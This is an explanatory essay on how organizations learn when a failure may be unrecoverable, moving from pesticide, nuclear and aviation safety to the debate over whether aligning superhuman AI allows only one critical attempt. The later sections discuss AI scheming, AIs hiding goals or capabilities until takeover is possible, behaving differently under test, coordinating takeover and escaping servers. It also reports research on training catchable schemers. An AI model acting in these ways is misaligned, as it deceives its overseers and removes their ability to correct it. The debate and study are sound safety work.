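# Organizational learning when AI alignment may allow no second try

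## Learning by trial and error, and why some organizations cannot

Organizational learning is the process by which companies, agencies and armed forces change how they work in response to experience. Most of it happens by trial and error: people try something, part of it goes wrong, and they look for the cause and fix it. Some organizations cannot rely on this. The armed forces of a nuclear power would learn a great deal from accidentally detonating one of their own weapons, but the harm would be unacceptable, so they have to learn how to prevent such an accident in some other way. Some AI researchers think the companies building the most capable AI systems are heading for a more severe version of this problem, in which a serious enough failure would leave nobody able to correct it.

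Research on how organizations manage without experiencing the failure that would teach them the most predates most of the worry about AI. Much of this research covers nuclear power, aviation and the military.

### What trial and error requires

In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates dangerous civilian technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe a simple cycle of acting, watching what happens, and changing whatever turned out badly. Pesticides are their main example. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after inorganic insecticides came into use in the 1870s. Orchard owners took an interest because they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists put a net over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to wait to spray until the trees had finished blossoming,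 and growers quickly did so.

This worked because it met three conditions that people rarely state when they recommend learning from mistakes. The growers could bear the loss, they could see it soon after it happened, and what they learned was worth far more than the bees that died.

Learning is very slow when the error is hard to see. Arsenic from the same generation of insecticides was building up in the soil the whole time. A few early tests were worrying, but more reassuring tests got wider publicity, and growers immediately got the higher crop yields they wanted. By the 1920s some orchard soils held up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and growers struggled to keep newly planted trees alive. Persuasive evidence against DDT, a later insecticide, took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

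Cost can rule out a trial as well. Engineers could in principle study reactor accidents by deliberately melting down a large reactor somewhere remote. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that danger is not the main objection. A meltdown can take many different courses and one test would follow only one of them, so even several tests would probably settle little.

Of these conditions, bearability is the only one that patience cannot replace. Late feedback slowed the regulation of pesticides but didn't stop it. An error too large to recover from ends trial and error, since there may not be anybody left to make the correction or anything left to correct. Morone and Woodhouse therefore argue that waiting for errors to emerge is an unpromising way to regulate some technologies, because exposure is worldwide and damage is irreversible.

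### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote that he thought people gave up on trial and error far too readily. He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience means accepting that errors will happen and learning from them how to cope better next time. Wildavsky held that resilience is usually better.

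Wildavsky objects that demanding trial without error reduces safety as well as convenience. Suppose a regulator allows a new product only after its maker has shown that it will do no harm. The rule keeps some harmful products off the market, but it also keeps out products that would have replaced something worse, and the people whom the older product goes on injuring are not counted as harmed by the rule. Wildavsky argues that people find safe practices partly by taking risks, and that every safety choice accepts one danger to avoid another. The history of pesticides gives him some support. Growers moved from arsenic compounds to DDT and its relatives, and then to chemicals that break down faster, partly because each generation had caused visible problems. Morone and Woodhouse judge that most Americans of the 1980s were safer from pesticides than their parents or grandparents had been.

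Wildavsky held to this view after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Days later, on April 1, 1979, he wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, denying that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" (Wildavsky 1979). He had good grounds in one respect, since people could survive the accident and study it. It was a financial disaster for the utility that owned the plant, but by Morone and Woodhouse's figures the average dose to residents within fifty miles was under 1 percent of the background radiation they receive in a year. The accident is much weaker evidence about what to do when an error might be a thousand times worse.

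Wildavsky granted that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm, and for the largest hazards this concession matters more than the general rule. Resilience requires that someone survive to recover. A town can rebuild a collapsed bridge, but rebuilding doesn't help the people who were on it, and the case for waiting to see whether a hazard causes harm gets weaker as the share of people exposed to it grows.

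Morone and Woodhouse describe an approach that combines both strategies. They had assumed that American regulators had done their job badly, and were surprised by how sensible the process looked when they examined it. In the ideal version, regulators begin with protections that assume the worst. They then reduce their uncertainty by testing and by monitoring the mishaps that still occur, giving priority to the most important risks. As results come in, they tighten or loosen the protections. People still learn from errors, but the precautions are meant to keep those errors small.

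Their strongest example is research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. The authorities banned the riskiest experiments, graded the rest by risk, and required containment to match. Scientists then tested worst-case scenarios under controlled conditions, concentrating on the bacterial strain that most experiments used. The results were reassuring, thousands of ordinary experiments produced no known health problems, and the authorities relaxed the rules step by step.

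The case is encouraging, but Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that it was the easiest of the five they studied, because laboratories could both contain the hazard and test it, which nobody can do with the ozone layer. None of the five cases followed the ideal scheme completely. They also acknowledge that the good American record might be luck, or that some of the harm might not have appeared yet, and they exclude military technology from the study.

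### Substitutes for failure

Organizations that succeed in avoiding accidents also have fewer accidents to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation, in *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022), describes commercial aviation as in a way a victim of its own success. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how an organization can learn when there has been only one relevant event, or none. It can get more out of the little experience it has, or simulate experience it has not had. In practice, it can study single events closely, collect near misses, and work through hypothetical histories. It can also learn from the failures of others.

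Studying an accident closely, as a detailed story rather than one data point, can expose a risky habit. On March 5, 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 crashed through a 14-foot metal blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), investigators learned that the pilots had used a "slam dunk" landing, with a steep and fast approach. Researchers now cite the crash as a clear example of a risky practice becoming common because nothing bad had visibly come of it.

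Near misses are far more common than accidents. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define them as events in which chance helped avert failure. According to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), a report on research led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, a crew member makes a potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. Very few of these errors end in an accident. Madsen's team found that US airlines learn well from accidents but ignore too many near misses. Dillon and Tinsley argue more broadly that organizations find near misses harder to learn from than obvious failures. A flight that lands safely can look like a success even if the crew made a potentially hazardous error.

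Simulation can be physical or imaginary. In July 1985, engineers at Idaho Falls deliberately caused a loss of coolant in a small reactor to learn more about the radioactive products that a serious accident would release. Morone and Woodhouse report that the test achieved its purpose, but they add that such tests reduce uncertainty about particular aspects of a reactor's behaviour and leave large uncertainties about the overall risk. This is roughly what one would expect, because engineers have to choose in advance which accident to stage.

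Organizations can learn from each other's failures. The Three Mile Island accident happened at one utility's plant, but it led to changes in the regulations on operator training, control panels, maintenance and emergency procedures, so companies that had never had such an accident learned from it too. This works less well between competitors. Levitt and March (1988) point out in *Organizational Learning* that a firm that shares its technical secrets can lose its competitive position.

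Levitt and March also describe superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which outcomes. The problem is worst for organizations with excellent records. If an organization always succeeds, its members associate success with whatever routines they follow, and early, fairly arbitrary choices determine which routines those are. Managers who were promoted for good results come to overestimate how much they can control the risks. So a long run without disaster is weak evidence that the people responsible know why none has happened.

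### High reliability, normal accidents and safety culture

Some organizations nevertheless seem to do very well under these conditions. A high-reliability organization runs hazardous technology with very few serious failures, and the public expects it to have none. The term comes from fieldwork that Berkeley researchers began in the 1980s on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Karlene Roberts, one of those researchers, looks back on the field in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* and reproduces her colleague Gene Rochlin's list of defining criteria. Such an organization has to maintain high levels of both service and safety, and cannot easily trade one for the other. It is also reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error "for fear that the first error will be the last trial".

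Roberts concedes that researchers still disagree about the definition. Most of them also start by picking organizations they already think are reliable, or ought to be. That makes it hard to tell which habits produce the reliability, because nobody has checked whether less reliable organizations have the same ones.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organization could solve the problem. His normal accident theory, from 1984, holds that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators did not foresee and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled one, a fault spreads before anybody can step in. "The system caused the accident, not the operators", Perrow wrote of Three Mile Island, as quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*. By "normal" he meant that such accidents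 follow from how the system works, however rare they may be. If he is right, drills and tests will catch the failures that people anticipated but miss the unforeseen combination that causes the accident.

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization's members treat danger, bad news and pressure to proceed. Suppose an engineer reports an odd reading the day before a deadline. Her manager might stop to look into it, while a manager at another company with identical written procedures might ask whether she is sure she wants to raise it now. Culture affects learning because an organization can't learn from a near miss if the person who saw it keeps quiet. An organization can also fail in a subtler way, without anyone hiding anything. Roberts cites the sociologist Barry Turner, who remarked in 1978, half in caricature, that organizations coordinate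 themselves by getting their decision makers to neglect the same kinds of considerations.

### Alignment and existential risk

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system on examples and feedback rather than writing out its goals, and then check what it does, so a mismatch can survive training unnoticed. Much of the work on today's systems is trial and error. A model misbehaves, somebody reports it, and the developer changes the training.

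Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might not leave room for that last step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early, deliberately simple example in *Existential Risks* (2002). Someone tells a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine does what it was told, but the goal was a mistake, and by the time anyone can see that, it is too late to fix.

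Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argues that people's instincts and institutions for handling danger developed through long experience of epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents, all of which humanity survived and could adjust to afterwards. With an existential risk, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People must therefore foresee the threat and pay for prevention before they have seen the harm. Bostrom firmly favors anticipation for this class of hazard, and Wildavsky's concession about large-scale harm allows for this position.

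Bostrom's point concerns the disaster itself. Tests, close calls and smaller failures may still come before it, though how much they would reveal is a separate question. AI researchers also dispute whether aligning superhuman AI really would be a single critical attempt. If an organization does face such an attempt, all of its learning has to come before the disaster.

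## The argument that aligning superhuman AI is a single critical attempt

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about advanced AI. His 2022 *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone. One is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, so that nobody could correct a failure of alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that practically all of the real danger comes from having to succeed on that first try. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

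Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Cursed Problem*, one of the book's online resources, defines the goal as getting useful work from a superhuman AI, reliably and without a catastrophe. That does not require perfection, and in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a sufficiently useful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

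### The premises

The argument has six steps.

1. Developers will eventually build AI systems that could take control from humanity if they tried.
2. If those systems try, they will succeed, and nobody will be able to undo it.
3. Until then, developers can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to take over.
4. An AI that can take over has options that a weaker AI lacks, and it may also think differently, so it may not behave as the weaker AI did.
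5. The methods developers use to align AI must therefore work in the new conditions before anyone has tried them there.
6. Complicated systems often fail the first time people run them in new conditions, and people understand AI much less well than they understand most of what they build.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that alignment will almost certainly fail if companies carry on as they are, and that governments should stop them. A cautious company can't solve the problem by building only weak AI, because its competitors will build something stronger. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too.

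A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers test an AI system and those in which people use it. A self-driving car that learned to drive in sunshine faces one when it snows. Developers usually respond by observing how the system fails in the new conditions and training it further. With superhuman AI, that failure would be a takeover, after which developers could not retrain the system.

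None of the six steps requires AI to improve suddenly or a single AI to act alone. Much of the later dispute is about whether the argument still implicitly depends on one of these assumptions.

### Bob as mock dictator

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two sets of conditions Before and After. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates them mainly with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country. As a precaution, you first make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses his power.

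Bob behaves well in the town, but this is little evidence of how he would behave as dictator of the country, because a power-hungry Bob who can plan ahead would pass the test just as a decent Bob would. The townspeople are watching, and if he misbehaves they can beat him up and deny him the real job. As dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and rig the next election.

Tricking Bob into believing that he already controls the army might improve the test. The equivalent for AI is to convince a fairly weak model that it has a chance to take over, and train it not to take the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that is dumb enough to fool. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. An AI that could actually take over will have real options, and will probably be much better at telling them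 from fake ones.

Developers could also try to read the AI's mind. With a good enough theory of how it thinks, they could predict what it would do if it had a real opportunity, or create a similar state of mind in the laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in principle, but object that the prediction depends on a theory nobody can check under the conditions that matter. If the AI designs smarter successors, developers also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

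One thought experiment illustrates how badly a well-supported theory can fail. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newtonian mechanics, which makes superb predictions about almost everything but breaks down at speeds close to that of light. The only warnings are a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to refuse permission for the delivery on the basis of those anomalies.

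The story makes its point partly because it involves a delivery that Newton's theory can't handle, though the same theory was good enough to get people to the Moon. Whether a theory still works in new conditions depends heavily on how much they differ from the old ones, and for AI nobody has a good way to measure that difference.

### What "first critical try" leaves open

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to define the phrase in 2024 and found that it covers many situations that should worry nobody. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical attempt with respect to whether it contains a deadly poison, because they could not learn from the mistake if it did. They drink it anyway because bottled water is almost never poisoned. Similarly, if a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano somehow set off an eruption that wiped out humanity, nobody could learn from the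 error, but the experiment can still be reasonable if the evidence against that happening is strong enough.

Carlsmith also notes that if people never want a certain failure to happen, they have to avoid it the first time and every time after. This is true of many failures, even mild ones. With AI, people can still learn from everything short of the final disaster. For example, they might catch an AI trying to take over and study what it did.

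People sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. They generally do it by working in safer settings that are similar enough to the dangerous one to justify confidence. He thinks much of the worry about AI is a suspicion that this won't be possible, because the safer settings may be too different or the AI may work against the people trying to learn about it.

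### Four ways for AIs to gain the upper hand

Carlsmith ties the critical attempt to the moment when AIs first gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position from which an AI or group of AIs would succeed in taking over if it tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AIs being unable to take over, so they have to rely on the AIs not wanting to. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

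| Kind | What it means | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate the attempt | Harder to avoid, and likely to arise eventually if development continues unabated |
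| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if many AIs sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because keeping the AIs from communicating would not prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have longer to notice and respond |

Coordination among AIs is difficult to rule out because people would probably rely on some AIs to prevent another from taking over. Defending a network against a superhuman hacker might require a superhuman AI, and supervising an AI whose work no human understands might require another AI. The more people rely on AIs to keep each other in check, the more power the AIs hold collectively. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that people would get only one chance to make several superhuman AIs police each other successfully.

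Carlsmith thinks software without goals of its own and tools whose properties humans can verify could do part of the guarding. Developers could also deny AIs the private channels they would need to plan together. He thinks this last measure could help with AIs that are only somewhat superhuman but would be difficult with much more capable ones.

AIs might also seek power at the same time without any agreement. A war could make seizing power more attractive to many of them at once. Or one AI could try to seize power, and the others might decide to act before people tightened security. If two AIs escaped from a developer's servers six months apart, people would have a fair chance of dealing with the first escape before the second, but a gap of a few days would be much worse.

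Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when a critical attempt is happening, and a success may lead to further attempts with more powerful AI. An organization would therefore have to be ready without knowing when an attempt will come or whether it will be the only one.

### Finality and learning beforehand

The argument combines two separate claims. The first is that a failure at the critical attempt would be final, and the second is that work at lower stakes can't teach people enough to succeed. The pessimism depends on the second claim. If only the first is true, the situation is frightening but familiar, and the remedy is to practise at lower stakes until everyone is confident.

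Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, drew this distinction soon after *AGI Ruin* came out, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accuses Yudkowsky of often blurring the two claims. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. For example, researchers can build small models of alignment failures and try to meet standards that nobody can meet yet for understanding an AI's internal workings.

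*AGI Ruin* acknowledges that people can learn many things from weaker systems and can deliberately bring on some problems early to study them. Yudkowsky thought this would help only if researchers foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced them in the laboratory, and found solutions that also worked later. He was especially worried about AIs learning to fake good behaviour. He reasoned that if this problem appears at about the average time, around half of the others will first appear after AIs have begun deceiving people.

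Christiano thinks the consequences of this are less bad than they sound. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance, and that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the other problems, while if they solve it, they can go on to study the others. He also doubts that anyone will have to make a single large leap. Developers train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so a method only has to carry over to a slightly smarter system each time.

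Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky is not very reassuring, though, and he worries mainly about organizations. Most engineers eventually have to solve their problems because the product doesn't work otherwise. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so that "reality doesn't force us to solve the problem" until it is too late. He concludes that the lack of a second try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. A company could be able to run every experiment it needed and still not run them, because its products don't depend on the results.

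### Barak and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

The fullest public exchange on the question followed the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, agrees that AI won't be safe by default and that many things could go badly wrong. His main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares see a sharp line between Before and After, where he sees a continuum.

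AI has improved quickly so far, but without a single leap from below human level to above it. Barak expects this to continue, with different skills passing human level at different times. People will also be using AI, so their defences and research will improve as the danger grows. If alignment methods are failing, he expects increasingly large accidents long before one that kills everyone. He complains that the opposing view is "anti empirical", because its supporters can dismiss any encouraging result as evidence from Before.

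Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barak's post. He distinguished an earlier period, when people survive their mistakes and can study them, from a later one, when a mistake leaves nobody alive to study it. A smooth transition between the two, he wrote, "does not change the need to generalize across them". He added that he knew of no way to say this without some audiences hearing a different claim, about sudden progress or a single dominant AI.

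Barak answered with a more realistic career for Bob. In his version, many generations of Bobs will start with an intern's work, move on to a junior employee's, and later manage teams of other Bobs. One might become the real mayor of a town and then run a province. For this to end in disaster without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes in its other work. Barak finds that very unlikely.

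Barak sees researchers as always trying to get from the problems they have already studied to the next, slightly harder one. Several commenters questioned whether a takeover is just one more problem in that series, and one asked whether there would ever be AIs that could succeed at a takeover if they tried. Barak replied that if progress continued on its current path, AI models would become deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure, and if they all then turned malicious at once, they could do damage up to the level of extinction. He therefore accepts that the dangerous conditions may come, but hopes that by then researchers will have strong ways to measure and monitor the risk.

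Another commenter suggested that each new model might be a little more likely than the last to cause a catastrophe, but that a medium-sized catastrophe would not necessarily come first. This seems to me the weakest point in Barak's case. He has good evidence that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, but his case also requires harms to grow smoothly. An army that gains one soldier a day grows smoothly, yet its general can go from having no chance of a successful coup to having a good one without ever attempting a small coup.

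Barak also conceded that people might see the failures, "explain away" what they saw, and still end up in a very bad place. He wrote that humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than missing its only one. This may be the more familiar danger to someone studying organizations. Dillon and Tinsley found that people easily mistake a near miss for a success.

### AIs that wait

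Barak's expectation of early warnings depends on misaligned AIs revealing their misalignment. But if a capable AI wants something its developers don't want, and would lose everything by being caught, its best plan may be to behave well until it can win. Researchers call this scheming. In an earlier report, Carlsmith estimated a 25 percent chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to do it. He reasoned that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, because doing well in training is a good way to gain power for almost any purpose.

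A commenter on Barak's post illustrated the problem with invented numbers. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try as soon as it thinks the chance has reached 23 percent. Without interference, it would do nothing for 22 days. If its developers convince it that its chances are five points better than they are, it tries on day 18, when the real chance is 18 percent. If the developers are lucky, they stop it and learn something. But they don't know the threshold. If the AI is waiting for 99 percent, the same deception leads it to try when its real chance is 94 percent.

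Barak objected that this argument treats AI as a single agent. Many copies will be running at several companies, and even if they all make the same calculation, some of those that try to escape will probably get caught. He also thinks that if AIs develop a tendency to pursue hidden goals, researchers will be able to track whether it grows, shrinks or stays the same from one generation to the next. He finds it far-fetched that a model would care only about taking over the world and wait patiently for a later generation to do it.

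Christiano gave another reason for doubt in 2022. Training rewards AIs for impressive work, so it selects strongly against any AI that hides how capable it is. This should make hidden abilities rarer, but it does much less to prevent an AI from working as hard as it can while hiding only its goals.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a position between Barak and Yudkowsky. He wrote in the same discussion that people will probably be able to study AIs that hide their intentions before such AIs become unstoppable, but that this could easily go badly. These AIs don't want anyone to detect or study them. Training highly capable AIs is expensive, so researchers may have only a few different ones to examine. Researchers may also be in a great hurry if AI is already speeding up AI research.

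Greenblatt described a pessimistic case in which every scheming AI above capability level X is smart enough to hide reliably, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. If a new training method makes the signs of scheming disappear in an AI just below X, researchers can't easily tell whether it stopped the scheming or taught the AI to hide it better.

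Greenblatt (October 2025), in *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)*, proposes deliberately training many weak AIs to scheme, choosing ones that researchers can catch repeatedly. Researchers would use these AIs to improve their detection methods and to learn how scheming arises. They would then apply what they learned to slightly more capable AIs and repeat the process at each level.

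The plan works like a proof by induction, and Greenblatt lists the ways it could fail in those terms. The base case would fail if the methods didn't work even on the weakest AIs that can scheme. The methods might also work at one level but lose some of their power at each step up, until they are too weak for the strongest AIs. Or there might be a jump somewhere that is too large to cross in small steps. He expects most of the difficulty to be in the steps, because scheming gets harder to study as AIs improve and researchers can run fewer experiments on larger models.

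Greenblatt does not know how anyone would become highly confident that the plan was working, though he thinks there would be a decent chance of substantial warning signs if it failed. This is roughly what Barak needs to be right, but it falls well short of the assurance people would want before the critical attempt.

### Does the argument need sudden progress?

The critic Clara Collier makes a related objection in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book in the magazine *Asterisk*. She says that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explain why AI should leap from subhuman to superhuman, though she thinks their argument depends on that leap. If progress is continuous, whether slow or fairly fast, she writes, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal." In her reading, they can claim that there is only one shot because they assume that nobody can learn anything about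 superhuman AI from today's AI, which is too different.

Collier adds that the evidence has gone against sudden progress. AI has followed fairly predictable trends and has spent a good deal of time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once expected it to cross almost at once. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his argument didn't depend on a sudden leap, but Collier was not persuaded.

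*Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) is a reply by the alignment researcher and novelist Max Harms. He compares aligning superhuman AI to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late, leaving time for one attempt. Much of what people already know about spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt, because the result of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms thinks Collier is attacking a misreading of Yudkowsky, who in his view considers current work relevant but insufficient.

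Harms grants that a long, slow period with weaker AI would help, because people would fail at some easier tasks and get better at alignment. But he doesn't count this as more than one attempt, since a weak AI that tries to take over and fails gives people no experience with one that is strong enough to succeed. He also denies that continuous progress has to be slow. The takeover story in the book features AIs that can't improve themselves much, to show that the argument works without an intelligence explosion.

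Harms is right on the narrow point that people's ability to recover from a failure does not depend on how quickly AI became able to cause it. Collier's criticism is a stronger challenge to the book's confidence. Calling current work insufficient rather than irrelevant makes the question one of degree, namely whether researchers will learn enough. Sudden progress would leave them no time to learn. If progress is gradual, Yudkowsky and Soares need some other reason to be nearly certain that the learning will fall short, such as AIs that wait or companies that ignore what they find.

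### What would count as evidence

The two sides make some different predictions. Barak expects that if AI is on course for disaster, the harm it causes will grow roughly exponentially beforehand. In the discussion of the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, told him he would be more hopeful if one kind of failure happened repeatedly before any AI could win outright. In each case, an AI would scheme against the company that built it, take over the company's data center or win its leaders' trust, and do more damage before people caught it and shut it down. These failures would give people several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that strength, but Kokotajlo did not expect them to happen. He thinks progress will be fairly continuous but too fast.

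A series of alarming incidents would therefore support the more optimistic theory, as long as people caught the AIs and learned from what happened. Barak would be wrong if the serious failures never came and people lost control of AI anyway, but by then nobody could use that knowledge.

Good behaviour could also count as evidence. Another commenter, more pessimistic than Barak, asked for models that almost never fail at alignment on tasks within their abilities, with failures including such things as lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's code. The commenter would also have been encouraged if researchers completely understood GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. The idea is that people should succeed at the easy cases before anyone trusts them with the hard one.

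If reports of bad behaviour become rarer, alignment may be improving, or the AIs may be getting better at recognizing tests. Crediting alignment work in the second case would be close to what Levitt and March call superstitious learning, where an organization credits its routines for a success that had some other cause.

So it matters a great deal whether AIs act differently when they think someone is testing them. Christiano said in November 2026 that they can notice a test and already adjust their behaviour to suit what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Apollo Research's *Science of Scheming*, from January 2026, reports behaviour close to scheming in current models, including sometimes hiding what they can do. Both sides can cite this evidence, because AIs are starting to do what Yudkowsky feared and researchers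 can still catch at least some of them at it, as Barak predicted.

Researchers may not be able to keep this up. Apollo Research also describes a developer running so many AIs on its own research that humans can no longer meaningfully supervise most of the work. Failures could then appear in company records that nobody reads.

### Where opinion stood in late 2026

A spring 2026 reappraisal of *AGI Ruin* found that the four years since the 2022 dispute had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Much as Christiano had expected, developers were training AIs on large numbers of short tasks and then using them for longer ones. The sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky warned of had not happened, and each generation of models posed only a slightly different alignment problem from the last. The reviewer still accepted the central premise that an AI able to take over is in a different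 environment from one that isn't, and might behave differently there.

Some readers of the reappraisal were unconvinced. One argued that the danger might stay near zero through several generations of models and then climb steeply, even if capabilities rose at a constant rate. In that case, people could learn little from a good record with the earlier models about where the climb begins.

Christiano became much more worried. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth. An ordinary person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He also said that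 the previous three to six months looked roughly like what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad.

In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the chance of superhuman AI within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also thought no single current approach to alignment had a better than even chance of keeping such AI under control. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

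His reasons overlap with Yudkowsky's. He and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton share the concern that training rewards AIs for getting high scores rather than for helping people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). An AI trained this way can produce the answers people like without having the goals they intended, and testers who look only at the answers may not notice.

Christiano has moved less toward Yudkowsky's position than this might suggest. He had already written in 2022 that a takeover could be abrupt, that dangerous AI might arrive soon, and that people might not agree about the danger until it had arrived. It is consistent to believe that people can learn from earlier failures but are not learning fast enough.

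Many of his worries in 2026 were about the AI companies. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He told Patel that the companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a company that saw its AI going wrong might not dare to slow down, because a rival could steal the same AI and carry on. He also doubted that the companies' risk assessment and governance were mature enough for them to notice when things were starting to go wrong, or to respond properly.

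## Aircraft carriers and air traffic control: studies of organizations held to a no-failure standard

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley began studying organizations that seemed very good at spotting trouble early and responding to it, which Christiano doubted AI companies could do. According to Roberts, who ran the project with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, the group was interested in a growing number of catastrophes that organizations had partly brought on themselves, such as the Union Carbide disaster in Bhopal in 1984. They chose to study organizations that could easily have had a catastrophe and hadn't.

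### The Berkeley project

The group studied the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that ran a large power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Formal interviews and questionnaires had little value, because researchers need to know the basics of an organization before they can write sensible questions about it. So the team did intensive case studies and spent a lot of time watching. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes following two carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

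Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini published the best-known account of the results in 1991, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. US air traffic controllers handled aircraft more than 75 million times a year without a mid-air collision between aircraft they were actively directing by radar. On the carriers, two aircraft touched about once in every 7,000 deck moves. During a deployment of six to eight months, a carrier's aircraft made 8,000 to 10,000 landings, each stopped by a deck cable that caught a hook on the aircraft.

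La Porte and Consolini called this way of working "trials without errors", meaning that an organization operates again and again while entirely avoiding the failures it considers unacceptable. The phrase is a little misleading, since aircraft did sometimes bump into each other.

How impressive the record is depends on what one compares it with. Roberts suggested in 1990 that an organization counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that a hazardous operation could arguably fail at any second, so an organization with an accident every day might pass this test. They would compare accident rates instead, and they say carrier landings have a higher rate than many other high-risk activities. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022),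 in a more sympathetic account, *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, explain that the Berkeley group also used rates, such as collisions per aircraft movement.

### Setting the cables

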